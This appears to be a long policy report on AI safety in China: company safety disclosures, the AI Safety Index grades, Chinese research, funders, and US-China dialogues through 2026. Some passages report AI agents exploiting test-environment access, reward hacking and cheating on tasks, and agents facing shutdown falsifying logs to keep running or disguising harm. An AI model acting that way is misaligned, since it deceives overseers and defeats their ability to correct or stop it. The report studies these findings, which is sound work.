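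Chinese companies also publish few safety test results. SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results available by launch day. It counted only specific results for a named model, not general statements that a company had tested it.

The 3.6% figure makes the companies look worse than it should, because it covers five years and a very large number of releases, and few people would expect a separate safety report for every one. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers, and companies may run tests that they do not publish. SemiAnalysis's stronger evidence is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public results on all three of hacking, biological risks and loss of control.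 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their main releases.

The state may sometimes be the obstacle to openness. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and said all of them were already public. The company later took the list down and now says on its website that future findings will go through state databases. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville doubts that a Chinese laboratory would publicly disclose an accident like OpenAI's.

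Colville found that the companies' technical papers openly describe agents that exploited network access their test environments had allowed them, and in some cases crashed the company's own infrastructure. None described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment. In June, Alibaba's Qwen team wrote that reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, is inevitable when developers keep optimising for an imperfect goal. The team therefore understands one of the main problems that Western safety researchers study, but outsiders still cannot check what the company does about it.

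### The AI Safety Index

The most systematic comparison of Chinese and Western companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a questionnaire up to 3 June. Seven experts graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The panel included Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. A score of 4 is an A and 0 is an F. The table also gives scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

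| Company | Overall grade | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | F | F |
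| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

Three American companies score far higher than the rest, among which Chinese and Western companies score about the same. The three Chinese companies average 0.74, and the other three Western companies, Meta, xAI and France's Mistral, average 0.77.

Z.ai and Alibaba get their best scores on current harms, where they beat Meta and xAI. One would expect this if Chinese companies mainly do what their regulators ask, since those regulators focus mostly on current harms. All three Chinese companies got an F on existential safety, which covers a company's plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulations rather than the companies' own leadership. They called leaving the whole matter to government guidance "complete passivity".

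Chinese AI companies are waiting for the government, whose binding rules mostly cover content and individual applications. Nobody has a clear duty to find out whether a new model could escape its developer's control. Relying on regulators could be reasonable if they had rules for such models.

The index is somewhat biased toward companies that publish a lot and take part in Western initiatives. Its indicators include signing the EU's code of practice, answering the institute's questionnaire and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the questionnaire. A developer that tested thoroughly in private would score badly. Reviewers could also weight the indicators as they liked, so a change of a tenth of a point between editions means little. DeepSeek's score, however, fell by more than half. The index uses evidence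 from before Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, and it leaves out Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and its counterparts

Chinese researchers have come closer to Western practice than Chinese companies have. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets two kinds of threshold. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend work on it or not deploy it.

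The laboratory then tested about 20 Chinese and Western models against the framework, including some from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests covered hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-copying and the ability to do AI research, among other things. No model crossed a red line, but some crossed yellow ones. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the findings resembled those of Western laboratories. The Shanghai researchers had used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on subjects such as strategic deception and weapons of mass destruction.

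The laboratory's weakness is that it builds its own models, so it would be judging its competitors. Graylin and colleagues also found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to another company's model before release. CAICT's safety evaluations have a similar limit, because a company with something to hide can decline to take part. Ding (2026) explains in *ChinAI #351* that in 2026 CAICT invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish the results.

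Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as a coalition to deal with foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association also advises the government but did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself. Its address is at Tsinghua University. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computing; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

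In 2025 the association had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. The lack of a Chinese website suggests that its founders intended it for a foreign audience. But its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and an official of the economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs it. Singer and colleagues think that forming a coalition spared the government from choosing among rival institutes, so the association's loose form is not necessarily a sign of indifference. A central institute with the power to inspect models would be much better evidence that the government takes safety seriously.

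The volume of Chinese research has grown quickly. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), its report of that spring, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous half-year, a substantial share of them from 11 research groups. Its database later reached more than 700 Chinese safety papers for the 32 months from April 2023 to November 2025, or about 22 a month. If the rate was no more than 15 a month for the first 13 of those months, it must have averaged about 27 after that:

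(700 − 13 × 15) / 19 ≈ 27

The two counts may use different definitions of a safety paper, so the increase is approximate. Concordia AI released a new edition of the report, with an interactive website, in July 2026, according to its *AI Safety in China* archive.

Some of the papers deal directly with loss of control. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten frontier models in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and agents facing shutdown falsified logs to keep running. A team at Fudan University found that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to disguise the harm. Staff at Tencent and ByteDance have co-written other safety papers, so the companies have some contact with this research. But the number of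 papers does not show whether any developer changed a model because of them.

### Two impressions from Shanghai

At the World AI Conference of July 2026, President Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. A leading safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo, the consultant who favours technical safety talks, that Xi's comments could have been the researcher's own. In the report he wrote with Graylin and others, Triolo calls the speech groundbreaking and thinks outsiders should now take China's safety community seriously. He sees a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the testing tools and institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for.

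Graylin, who attended the same conference, was much less hopeful about the developers. He writes that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, already find the existing rules a burden, and largely leave loss of control out of their priorities. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Several developers, who would benefit from more chips, argued that Washington would supply them if it really cared about safety.

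Both impressions are probably accurate because Triolo and Graylin were mostly describing different people. Triolo concentrated on evaluators and policy institutes, where Graylin also noticed growing interest in loss of control. Graylin's account of the developers matters more for the safety of the next model, because developers decide what to train and when to release it. His account of the regulators has become outdated faster, because two months later TC260 published a framework that refers repeatedly to models deceiving their testers. However, regulators still spend much of their effort on content.

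Chinese leaders had used similar language before. In early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Chinese policy likewise treats safety as a condition for rapid development, not a reason to slow down.

Chinese reactions to Amodei's call for a slowdown show the same thing. China Daily called the American executives' proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and a foreign ministry spokesman spoke of "fearmongering", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, argues in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept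 that its own progress is the problem. This seems right, and it means that Beijing may resist the particular safety measures that would slow its progress.

ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* offers another reason official concern has produced so little. Many talented people in Beijing would like to work on safety full-time, but very few jobs exist. If so, counting the people who do this work would underestimate how many Chinese people care about it.

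### Western companies by the same tests

Most of these criticisms also apply to companies outside China. Mistral, for example, signed the Seoul commitments, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still asking it to publish a full safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have frameworks, but all four have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

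A Chinese company that promised to publish a safety framework and never did has broken its promise, while an American company that published one and later loosened it has arguably kept the letter of its promise. Outsiders can also see what the American company changed. That openness is a real advantage, but it would not by itself stop a dangerous release.

The leading American companies also have a better record of disclosing accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the public about several incidents involving their agents, though no comprehensive federal law required it. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing its incident but also blame for the incident itself, which was more serious than any known at a Chinese developer. It is unclear whether Chinese developers have had fewer accidents or reported fewer.

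Results from tests of models' behaviour do not divide neatly by country either. In a comparison that the safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models were the least likely to cheat on tasks. Open models from Z.ai, Moonshot and the American company Nvidia were among the worst, but xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 51% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 63%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

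The Chinese and American governments differ more than their companies do. China registers public chatbots under written rules that barely cover catastrophic risks. The United States has no such system, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive, citing national security, to order Anthropic to suspend its newly released model Fable 5 within days. American officials can therefore act quickly against the most dangerous model if they notice the danger. In China, companies know what officials will check and can neglect everything else.

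The sceptics are right that Chinese developers test and disclose less than the three leading American companies, but their argument is weaker when they treat this as peculiar to China. Meta, xAI and Mistral also have grades of D or F, and nobody proposes that governments ignore them for it.

### Why both readings call for attention

If Triolo's reading is right, Western governments have competent people to talk to in China and results worth reading. Because the Shanghai laboratory uses Inspect, British testers can repeat its work more easily. Chinese papers on agents that hide their mistakes are useful to developers in any country.

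If the sceptical reading is right, a Chinese company could release a dangerous model, possibly with open weights, without ever having tested for the danger. Foreign governments would then need to test Chinese models quickly, read Chinese technical papers for early signs of trouble, and have some way to learn of an accident that the company and its regulator would prefer to keep quiet. Schaefer, too, fears that Beijing would shut out other countries after a major incident.

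Both readings lead to the same conclusion, which would normally be a reason to be suspicious of the argument. It holds up here because the first reading calls for exchanges between scientists and the second for close monitoring, and outsiders have to investigate before they can tell which is needed. The argument would fail if Chinese developers were so careful that nobody else had to worry, or so far behind that their mistakes could not matter. The index grades are evidence against the first possibility, and the American and British tests are evidence against the second.

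The Chinese record suggests that outsiders have some influence, contrary to the objection that they can only watch. Chinese companies copied most of their 2024 commitments from the ones made in Seoul, and Concordia AI, which works closely with foreign researchers, now sits on TC260's AI safety working group. The compliance attitude that Graylin describes could even help. If developers do what the standards require and little more, one good requirement in the coming agent standard might change more than years of trying to persuade each company separately.

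Influence by example also works in the other direction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they would support a pause in frontier development, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. These companies therefore have a practical reason to learn what Chinese developers test and whether they keep their promises. Each time an American company loosens a pledge, it gives its Chinese competitors a weaker example to copy.

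## How AI safety organisations and funders have treated China

Nonprofits and foundations that work on AI risk don't have to win elections or protect a chip industry, so they could give Chinese AI safety more attention than governments do. Some have paid for research on China and for meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. But the clearest examples in public grant records total little more than $2 million, and people in the field disagree about whether outsiders can influence what happens in China.

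### The case for working on China

The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours has recommended work on AI safety in China for longer than most organisations. It published its first guide to China-related careers in 2018, and in its current guide it says it would like more people to build expertise in the area. But it lists the path only as "sometimes recommended", depending on the person, and describes its own research on the subject as shallow.

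The guide argues that preventing an AI catastrophe is a global public good. Everyone benefits, but whoever does the work carries the burden, which may include slower progress at home, so even a large country has reason to do too little. Governments overcame a similar problem when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. The guide accepts that AI is harder because countries and companies expect large rewards for being first and may cut corners on safety to get them.

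80,000 Hours also doubts that the United States and China will solve this without deliberate effort. It cites power transition theory, which holds that conflict becomes more likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes about as powerful as the dominant country, but notes that scholars dispute the theory. The two governments also disagree about which uses of technology are legitimate, which makes it harder for them to understand each other.

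According to the guide, the people best suited to the work speak Mandarin and English well, have good judgement, and can stay sympathetic to the other country when their colleagues are not. Most jobs in coordination don't depend on citizenship, and a mix of nationalities often helps. The guide suggests safety research at a Chinese company or university, policy work at a Western AI company, research at a think tank, and translation. It cites Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, for the observation that Western reporting on AI is quickly translated for Chinese readers, while Chinese writing takes much longer to reach English readers. Translators can reduce that imbalance without needing anything from either government.

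### The dangers the guide names

Some of this work could do harm. A safety researcher who joins a Chinese AI company might improve its practices or might just help it build more powerful models sooner. The guide gives similar warnings about American companies. Someone who helps two governments reach a compromise may also make a harmful use of AI easier. The guide's main concern is people acting alone, because one person's mistake can damage a whole field. For example, a clumsy approach to a Chinese ministry could make its officials wary of foreigners who contact them later.

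Both governments are also suspicious of people with ties to the other country. Helen Toner of Georgetown University has suggested that long stays in China, or close contact with Chinese nationals, could make it harder to get an American security clearance. 80,000 Hours has heard that even a visit might rule someone out of some Western government jobs. Britain has vetted Chinese postgraduates in AI since 2020. In China, studying abroad for more than six months can disqualify a person from some public jobs, such as certain police posts.

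Organisations also face government restrictions. In March 2021 China sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, which the guide calls Europe's leading think tank on China, as part of its response to Western sanctions on Chinese officials. Those affected were barred from travelling to China or doing business there. The United States restricts trade with several Chinese organisations that employ safety researchers, including Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy is among the Chinese bodies that have done most to promote international cooperation on safety, but an American who works on this there may lose the chance of a later government job.

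These problems compound one another. The work needs people who know both countries well, and both governments have made such people harder to employ.

### A sceptic in 2023

*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023) gives one of the bleakest views of Chinese AI safety, though Lao Mein thought the subject important. Lao Mein, a pseudonymous writer in China, posted it on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. Beijing had just proposed rules for generative AI, and some Western readers hoped this meant China would join a treaty to limit the technology. Lao Mein thought they were badly mistaken, arguing that the rules were meant to protect domestic stability and that a country can regulate its nuclear power stations without being ready to give up nuclear weapons.

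Lao Mein's post described a tiny field. On the Chinese forums for AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), Lao Mein found mostly expatriates and people living abroad, who wrote in English and repeated Western ideas. Concordia AI, the only significant safety organisation, was trying to recruit others to the field. Only one group did technical work on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its founder paid for everything himself because he could not navigate the Western grant system. Lao Mein guessed that Western and Chinese donors each assumed the other would have heard if the founder needed money.

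Lao Mein wrote "I see no field" after more than five years of attempts to build an AI safety field in China, and expected little change in another five. Lao Mein mainly attributed this to a shortage of people at ease with both Western altruists and Chinese engineers. When Lao Mein raised the danger with colleagues, they said the problem sounded interesting and that they might change jobs if a company paid well to work on it.

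Several readers objected to the post. One pointed out that it offered almost no evidence anyone could check. Another thought it unfair to the people who had been trying to build the field, since effective altruism had been far less familiar five years earlier, even in America. That reader's interview about AI safety with a Chinese magazine had drawn more than 100,000 views on the messaging service WeChat and only favourable comments. Someone else estimated that the team working on this had about ten people, and said it lacked money and, above all, talent. A member of the technical group confirmed that a shortage of funds was slowing its work.

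The best objection, from one reader, was that Beijing could accept a treaty limiting AI without sharing Western fears of extinction, if it saw the technology as a threat to stability and the United States accepted the same limits. Lao Mein answered that China wanted to be years ahead and would regard a tie as a defeat. Neither could prove the point in 2023, and the official record since then hasn't settled it.

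The description of the field is out of date. Chinese institutions have since formed a national safety association and published hundreds of safety papers. 80,000 Hours now lists safety research at Peking University, Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Fudan, among other places. Lao Mein's forecast of little change by 2028 has therefore already failed. The point about salaries has held up better, since ChinaTalk found that paid safety jobs in Beijing are still scarce.

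### What the funders spend

No public figure exists for how much the large AI safety funders spend on China-related work. Individual grants are public, but many cover an organisation's general costs, and the records seldom show how much of the organisation's work concerns China.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit that organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The grant page describes the purpose only as work on AI policy, so the money may also have paid for work other than the dialogues. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants to the same nonprofit of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, specifically for the dialogues.

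The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, of which $239,000 depended on other donors giving too. The fund advises the investor Jaan Tallinn, and the whole round came to $34.33 million:

719,000 ÷ 34,330,000 ≈ 2.1%

The Oxford lab was the only listed recipient with China in its name. Its 2.1% share of the money is weak evidence of neglect, since only 15 of the more than 80 recipients received more and all three panels of grant evaluators recommended funding it. The share is also a poor estimate of the fund's total spending on China. RAND's technology and security centre, for instance, may spend some of its $1.02 million on research on China, while the Oxford lab may spend part of its grant on subjects other than AI safety.

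The Future of Life Institute has a fellowship for doctoral students who study US-China AI governance. Its suggested topics include what kind of institution would suit the two countries and which features of AI make cooperation easier or harder. One example is the argument that arms control will be difficult because military AI looks so much like civilian AI.

None of these records explains why a funder chose this amount rather than a much larger one. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited applicants from anywhere in the world. Its guidelines ruled out work without major relevance to global catastrophe and work better suited to its other calls, but did not list China among the exclusions. A proposal on China was therefore eligible, but the guidelines don't show how many people submitted one or how many succeeded.

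The Chinese government could see a large American grant made directly to a Chinese university safety group as an attempt to gain influence over Chinese technology policy, even if the researchers welcomed the money. If it did, the recipients would suffer most. That would be a reasonable ground for paying for meetings and Western research instead, though it may not have been these funders' reason.

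### Scale, neglect and tractability

Effective altruists often compare problems by their scale, neglect and tractability, which means how much difference extra effort makes. The three combine by multiplication:

good done by one more person = (value of solving 1% of the problem) × (% of the problem solved by 1% more effort) × (% that one person adds to the effort)

The last term measures neglect. In round numbers, 80,000 Hours estimated that 100 people worked on coordination with China in 2021 and 1,000 on AI governance as a whole. One more person would therefore add 1% to the smaller effort and 0.1% to the larger one. If the two problems were equally large, coordination with China would be the better choice unless the same percentage increase in effort achieved less than a tenth as much there.

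A sceptic could easily doubt that more people should work on AI safety in China, however large and neglected the problem is. If outsiders have no influence there, their work would achieve nothing. If clumsy outreach sets the field back, more people would make things worse. Neglect can also be evidence that outsiders can't help, because some people may have stayed away after reaching that conclusion.

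80,000 Hours makes a similar concession. To have a large effect, someone must be in the right position when a decision comes up and have the judgement to improve it. AI must also turn out to be as consequential as people fear, and the coordination problem must be solvable without being certain to solve itself. As an illustration, if each of these four conditions had an even chance and they were independent, all four would hold about 6% of the time:

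0.5<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.06

The guide therefore says that a typical person in this career will probably have little impact, but recommends it because a few people may have a very large one. A foundation can accept this more easily than an individual can, because it can support 30 people and needs only a few to succeed.

The growth of the Chinese field is the obvious evidence that foreign organisations and funders have had some influence, but much of that growth came from inside China. The Carnegie Endowment traces the safety association to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Well-connected scholars and former officials then promoted the idea, while taking part in international discussions and responding to domestic priorities. Foreign ideas clearly reached them, but it is much harder to show that foreign money made a difference.

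Lao Mein, though a sceptic, gives one of the better reasons to think outsiders could matter. In *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, posted in May 2023, Lao Mein wrote that the Chinese government relies on expert opinion, and that its elites think like engineers and tend to take ideas seriously. The post still described a treaty as unlikely, because those experts did not yet see a real problem. If that is right, foreigners who want to influence Beijing should try to persuade Chinese scientists, as they do in the unofficial dialogues.

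### The unofficial dialogues

Yaqi Li's prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (The China Focus, 2026) describes how these exchanges continued while the governments were not talking about AI. Li has worked at several Chinese institutes that take part in such exchanges, so he may view the exchanges favourably, but the meetings and documents he lists are public.

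The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began their dialogue in October 2019. By Li's count it has met twelve times, with delegations of nearly 40 experts, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund it, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget. Its main product is a glossary comparing American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, which the two institutions published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. The glossary is not binding, but it could save officials from losing time in meetings because they use the same word for different things.

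The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior scientists together five times since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval and helping to develop weapons. The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai was about deception, and Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao took part. 80,000 Hours reports that the participants agreed that some systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' safety efforts.

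Other exchanges have developed around these two. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* records that Oxford researchers held a workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI and others in Shanghai on the day of the meeting there. A conference in Singapore produced a list of safety research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare the two countries' rules for frontier models.

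Li thinks the exchanges survived because they never depended on political leaders, unlike climate cooperation, which shrank when Trump withdrew support for it in his first term. He adds that both countries face the same technical risks, that many of the people involved know each other from places such as Oxford, and that no international body assesses AI risk the way the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the climate. The last point is overstated, since the scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley was meant to do part of that job.

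It is less clear that the dialogues changed what either government did. In September 2024, six months after the Beijing red lines, a Chinese government framework also warned of AI copying itself, but its drafters could have taken the idea from many sources. Official talks resumed in 2026, but Geopolitechs gives much of the credit to alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model.

Li acknowledges that the American experts who attend these dialogues mostly work in separate circles from the people who brief Congress on AI, and have different donors. No procedure brings the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary to the attention of the American standards agency. Chinese participants are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but leaves Western colleagues unsure whether the Chinese scholars are giving their own opinions. Li suggests that standards bodies in both countries appoint someone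 to follow the unofficial talks, and that governments hire more of the people who attend them.

The discussions have at least given officials proposals they could use and advance notice of possible Chinese objections. Some Americans have suggested starting with deliberate attempts to make models fail, tests for biological risks, and limits on what agents may do, Geopolitechs reports. One went further and proposed a built-in switch for shutting down a dangerous system. Some Chinese experts fear that joint testing would let foreigners collect intelligence on Chinese companies, and would probably refuse any inspection of a model's internal workings.

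On this evidence, the claim that outsiders have no influence is too strong. They can persuade leading Chinese scientists to sign specific statements about dangerous AI, and some of those scientists advise the government. It is still unknown whether that advice changes rules or companies' behaviour, so tractability is low or uncertain rather than zero. Spending a few million dollars on this work seems reasonable, but the case for spending hundreds of millions is weaker.

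### Race language among safety advocates

Safety advocates also disagree about how to talk about China. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, to arrive soon. He urged the United States to stay ahead of China, writing that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first".

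That September, the Future of Life Institute's policy director replied in *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) that a race makes sense only if somebody can win it. Brakel noted that Aschenbrenner himself had called controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem. If America built such systems first and lost control of them, Americans would die with everyone else. Brakel also used Aschenbrenner's comparison with nuclear weapons to argue that racing could cause a nuclear war, because a rival that expected America to gain a decisive military advantage might attack before it did.

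The first argument is stronger. The second requires leaders in Beijing to believe that AGI is close and would be decisive, but according to Scott Alexander, most of them don't believe in superintelligence. If he is right, they have less reason to attack but also less reason to negotiate.

Brakel admitted that cooperation would be foolish if China raced ahead regardless, and that China has its own opponents of restraint, including the science minister, Yin Hejun. But he thought the cautious side was winning, and cited a letter from Xi praising Andrew Yao and a Central Committee meeting that had addressed AI risk. He wanted the West to strengthen that side at the next two international meetings, in San Francisco and Paris. The United States left China out of the first and refused to sign the statement at the second, so his advice was never tested.

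Milder language has caused arguments too. In August 2023 a safety researcher complained to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, about a newsletter that described the United States and China as competing for chips. The researcher objected that companies, smugglers and ministries are not a single actor called "China", and that Google competes for chips with Microsoft more directly than with Alibaba. Someone replied that the American government has export controls because it cares whether Google or Alibaba gets the chips. Both were right, because "China" is accurate enough when Beijing decides to subsidise chips, but misleading when Moonshot makes a release that Beijing may not have asked for.

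Safety groups that want to be heard in Washington have an obvious reason to talk about competition. 80,000 Hours notes that national security think tanks may feel pressure to serve policymakers' wish for strategic advantage, and expects research groups with a longer-term focus to have more freedom to look for cooperation. But a group that has told Congress that America must beat China will find it awkward to ask it later to slow American companies down. Amodei is in this position, since he wants to keep China behind and also wants American developers to wait.

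### Political attacks on Chinese contacts

Contact with Chinese experts became a political liability in spring 2026. On 29 April, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion in the US Capitol on the existential threat of AI. Two of the four speakers were Chinese: Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Domino Theory reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Five days before the event, an official in Bessent's own department had announced that AI would be on the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's approach "dangerous", according to AEI, a conservative think tank.

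In May, Sam Lyman, a former adviser and chief speechwriter to Bessent, published the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). He described the discussion as the culmination of a foreign influence campaign against American data centres, whose construction Sanders had proposed to halt. His evidence about the two scholars was their articles and interviews in Chinese state media and Xue's post as an adviser to the State Council.

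An audience should know about Xue's official ties, but those ties were public, and they are also why an American might want to hear from him. Lyman does not show that Beijing arranged the invitation or told either man what to say. Lyman's institute campaigns for more American computing infrastructure, so it has an interest in discrediting opponents of data centres. The report concedes that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate on AI safety.

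In June Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on data centre policy (Senator Cotton's office, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). He cited the Sanders event and described Tsinghua as central to China's strategy of combining military and civilian research. In July six House members made a similar request in a letter that relied heavily on Lyman's report (Representative Gooden's office, 2026). In September two House Republicans asked the tax authorities to examine tax-exempt groups, according to Nomani and Mizell (2026) in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*.

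Neither letter to the Justice Department names an American AI safety organisation. Their main targets are a network of left-wing nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, and other foreign-funded opponents of data centres. Undisclosed foreign money in American politics raises legitimate questions, and the House members also cite OpenAI's report of influence operations linked to China. But Cotton's letter includes a public talk by two scholars in the same complaint as covert funding. A safety group that invites Zeng Yi to a conference now has to consider whether a future letter will name it.

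Safety organisations were already unpopular with the administration for other reasons. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the administration's attacks on effective altruism for spreading AI "doom". Critics consider these attacks a distraction from growing public concern about the technology. Several funders of work on China have roots in the movement or overlap with it. Opponents who already accuse them of exaggerating the danger could use a photograph of them with a State Council adviser to suggest that the exaggeration helps China.

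## The return to official talks in 2026

The Trump administration took office with little interest in the AI dialogue it inherited from the Biden administration, and its Action Plan of July 2025 did not propose talks with Beijing about accidents. Ten months later Trump agreed to such talks, and by late November 2026 he had discussed AI with Xi at three meetings. The two governments now say they will compare views on the risks and warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed to develop AI more slowly.

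### Mythos and the Chinese request for access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for reviving official talks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries and included no Chinese institution. When a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, Amodei refused.

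He had good reason to refuse. A model that helps defenders find software flaws can also help attackers, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check who else in China might use the think tank's account. But the refusal meant that a Chinese bank had to wait for others to fix software it shared with the rest of the world. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, cited Mythos when it argued that managing AI's risks had become a global issue, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

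The US government soon took over the decision about foreign access. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the government sent the company an export-control order covering foreign access to both models. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the consultant Triolo, who calls Chinese access "politically radioactive" in the United States.

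Bessent initially welcomed Mythos. Speaking in Washington in April, he called it a revolutionary step that would keep America ahead of China, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. The same month, an official in his department put AI on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing. The two reactions can be consistent, because a lead in hacking tools helps against another government but does not stop a criminal who gets hold of a comparable model. Four months after the Mythos announcement, Z.ai had a model that could build some kinds of exploit almost as well as Mythos, and it soon published the weights.

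### From Beijing to Washington

After Trump's visit of 13–15 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. The United States had published nothing similar when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared, but Bessent described the plan in interviews. He ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important results, alongside trade and investment, and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists.

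The Chinese announcement included no agenda. Chinese scholars suggested a much longer one than Bessent's, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wanted to extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and to add detailed working rules to it. He also wanted to discuss loss of control over AI agents and AI's effect on jobs. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed exchanging incident reports and methods for evaluating models, but said that China would not accept a passive role in a review system that the United States had designed alone. She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models.

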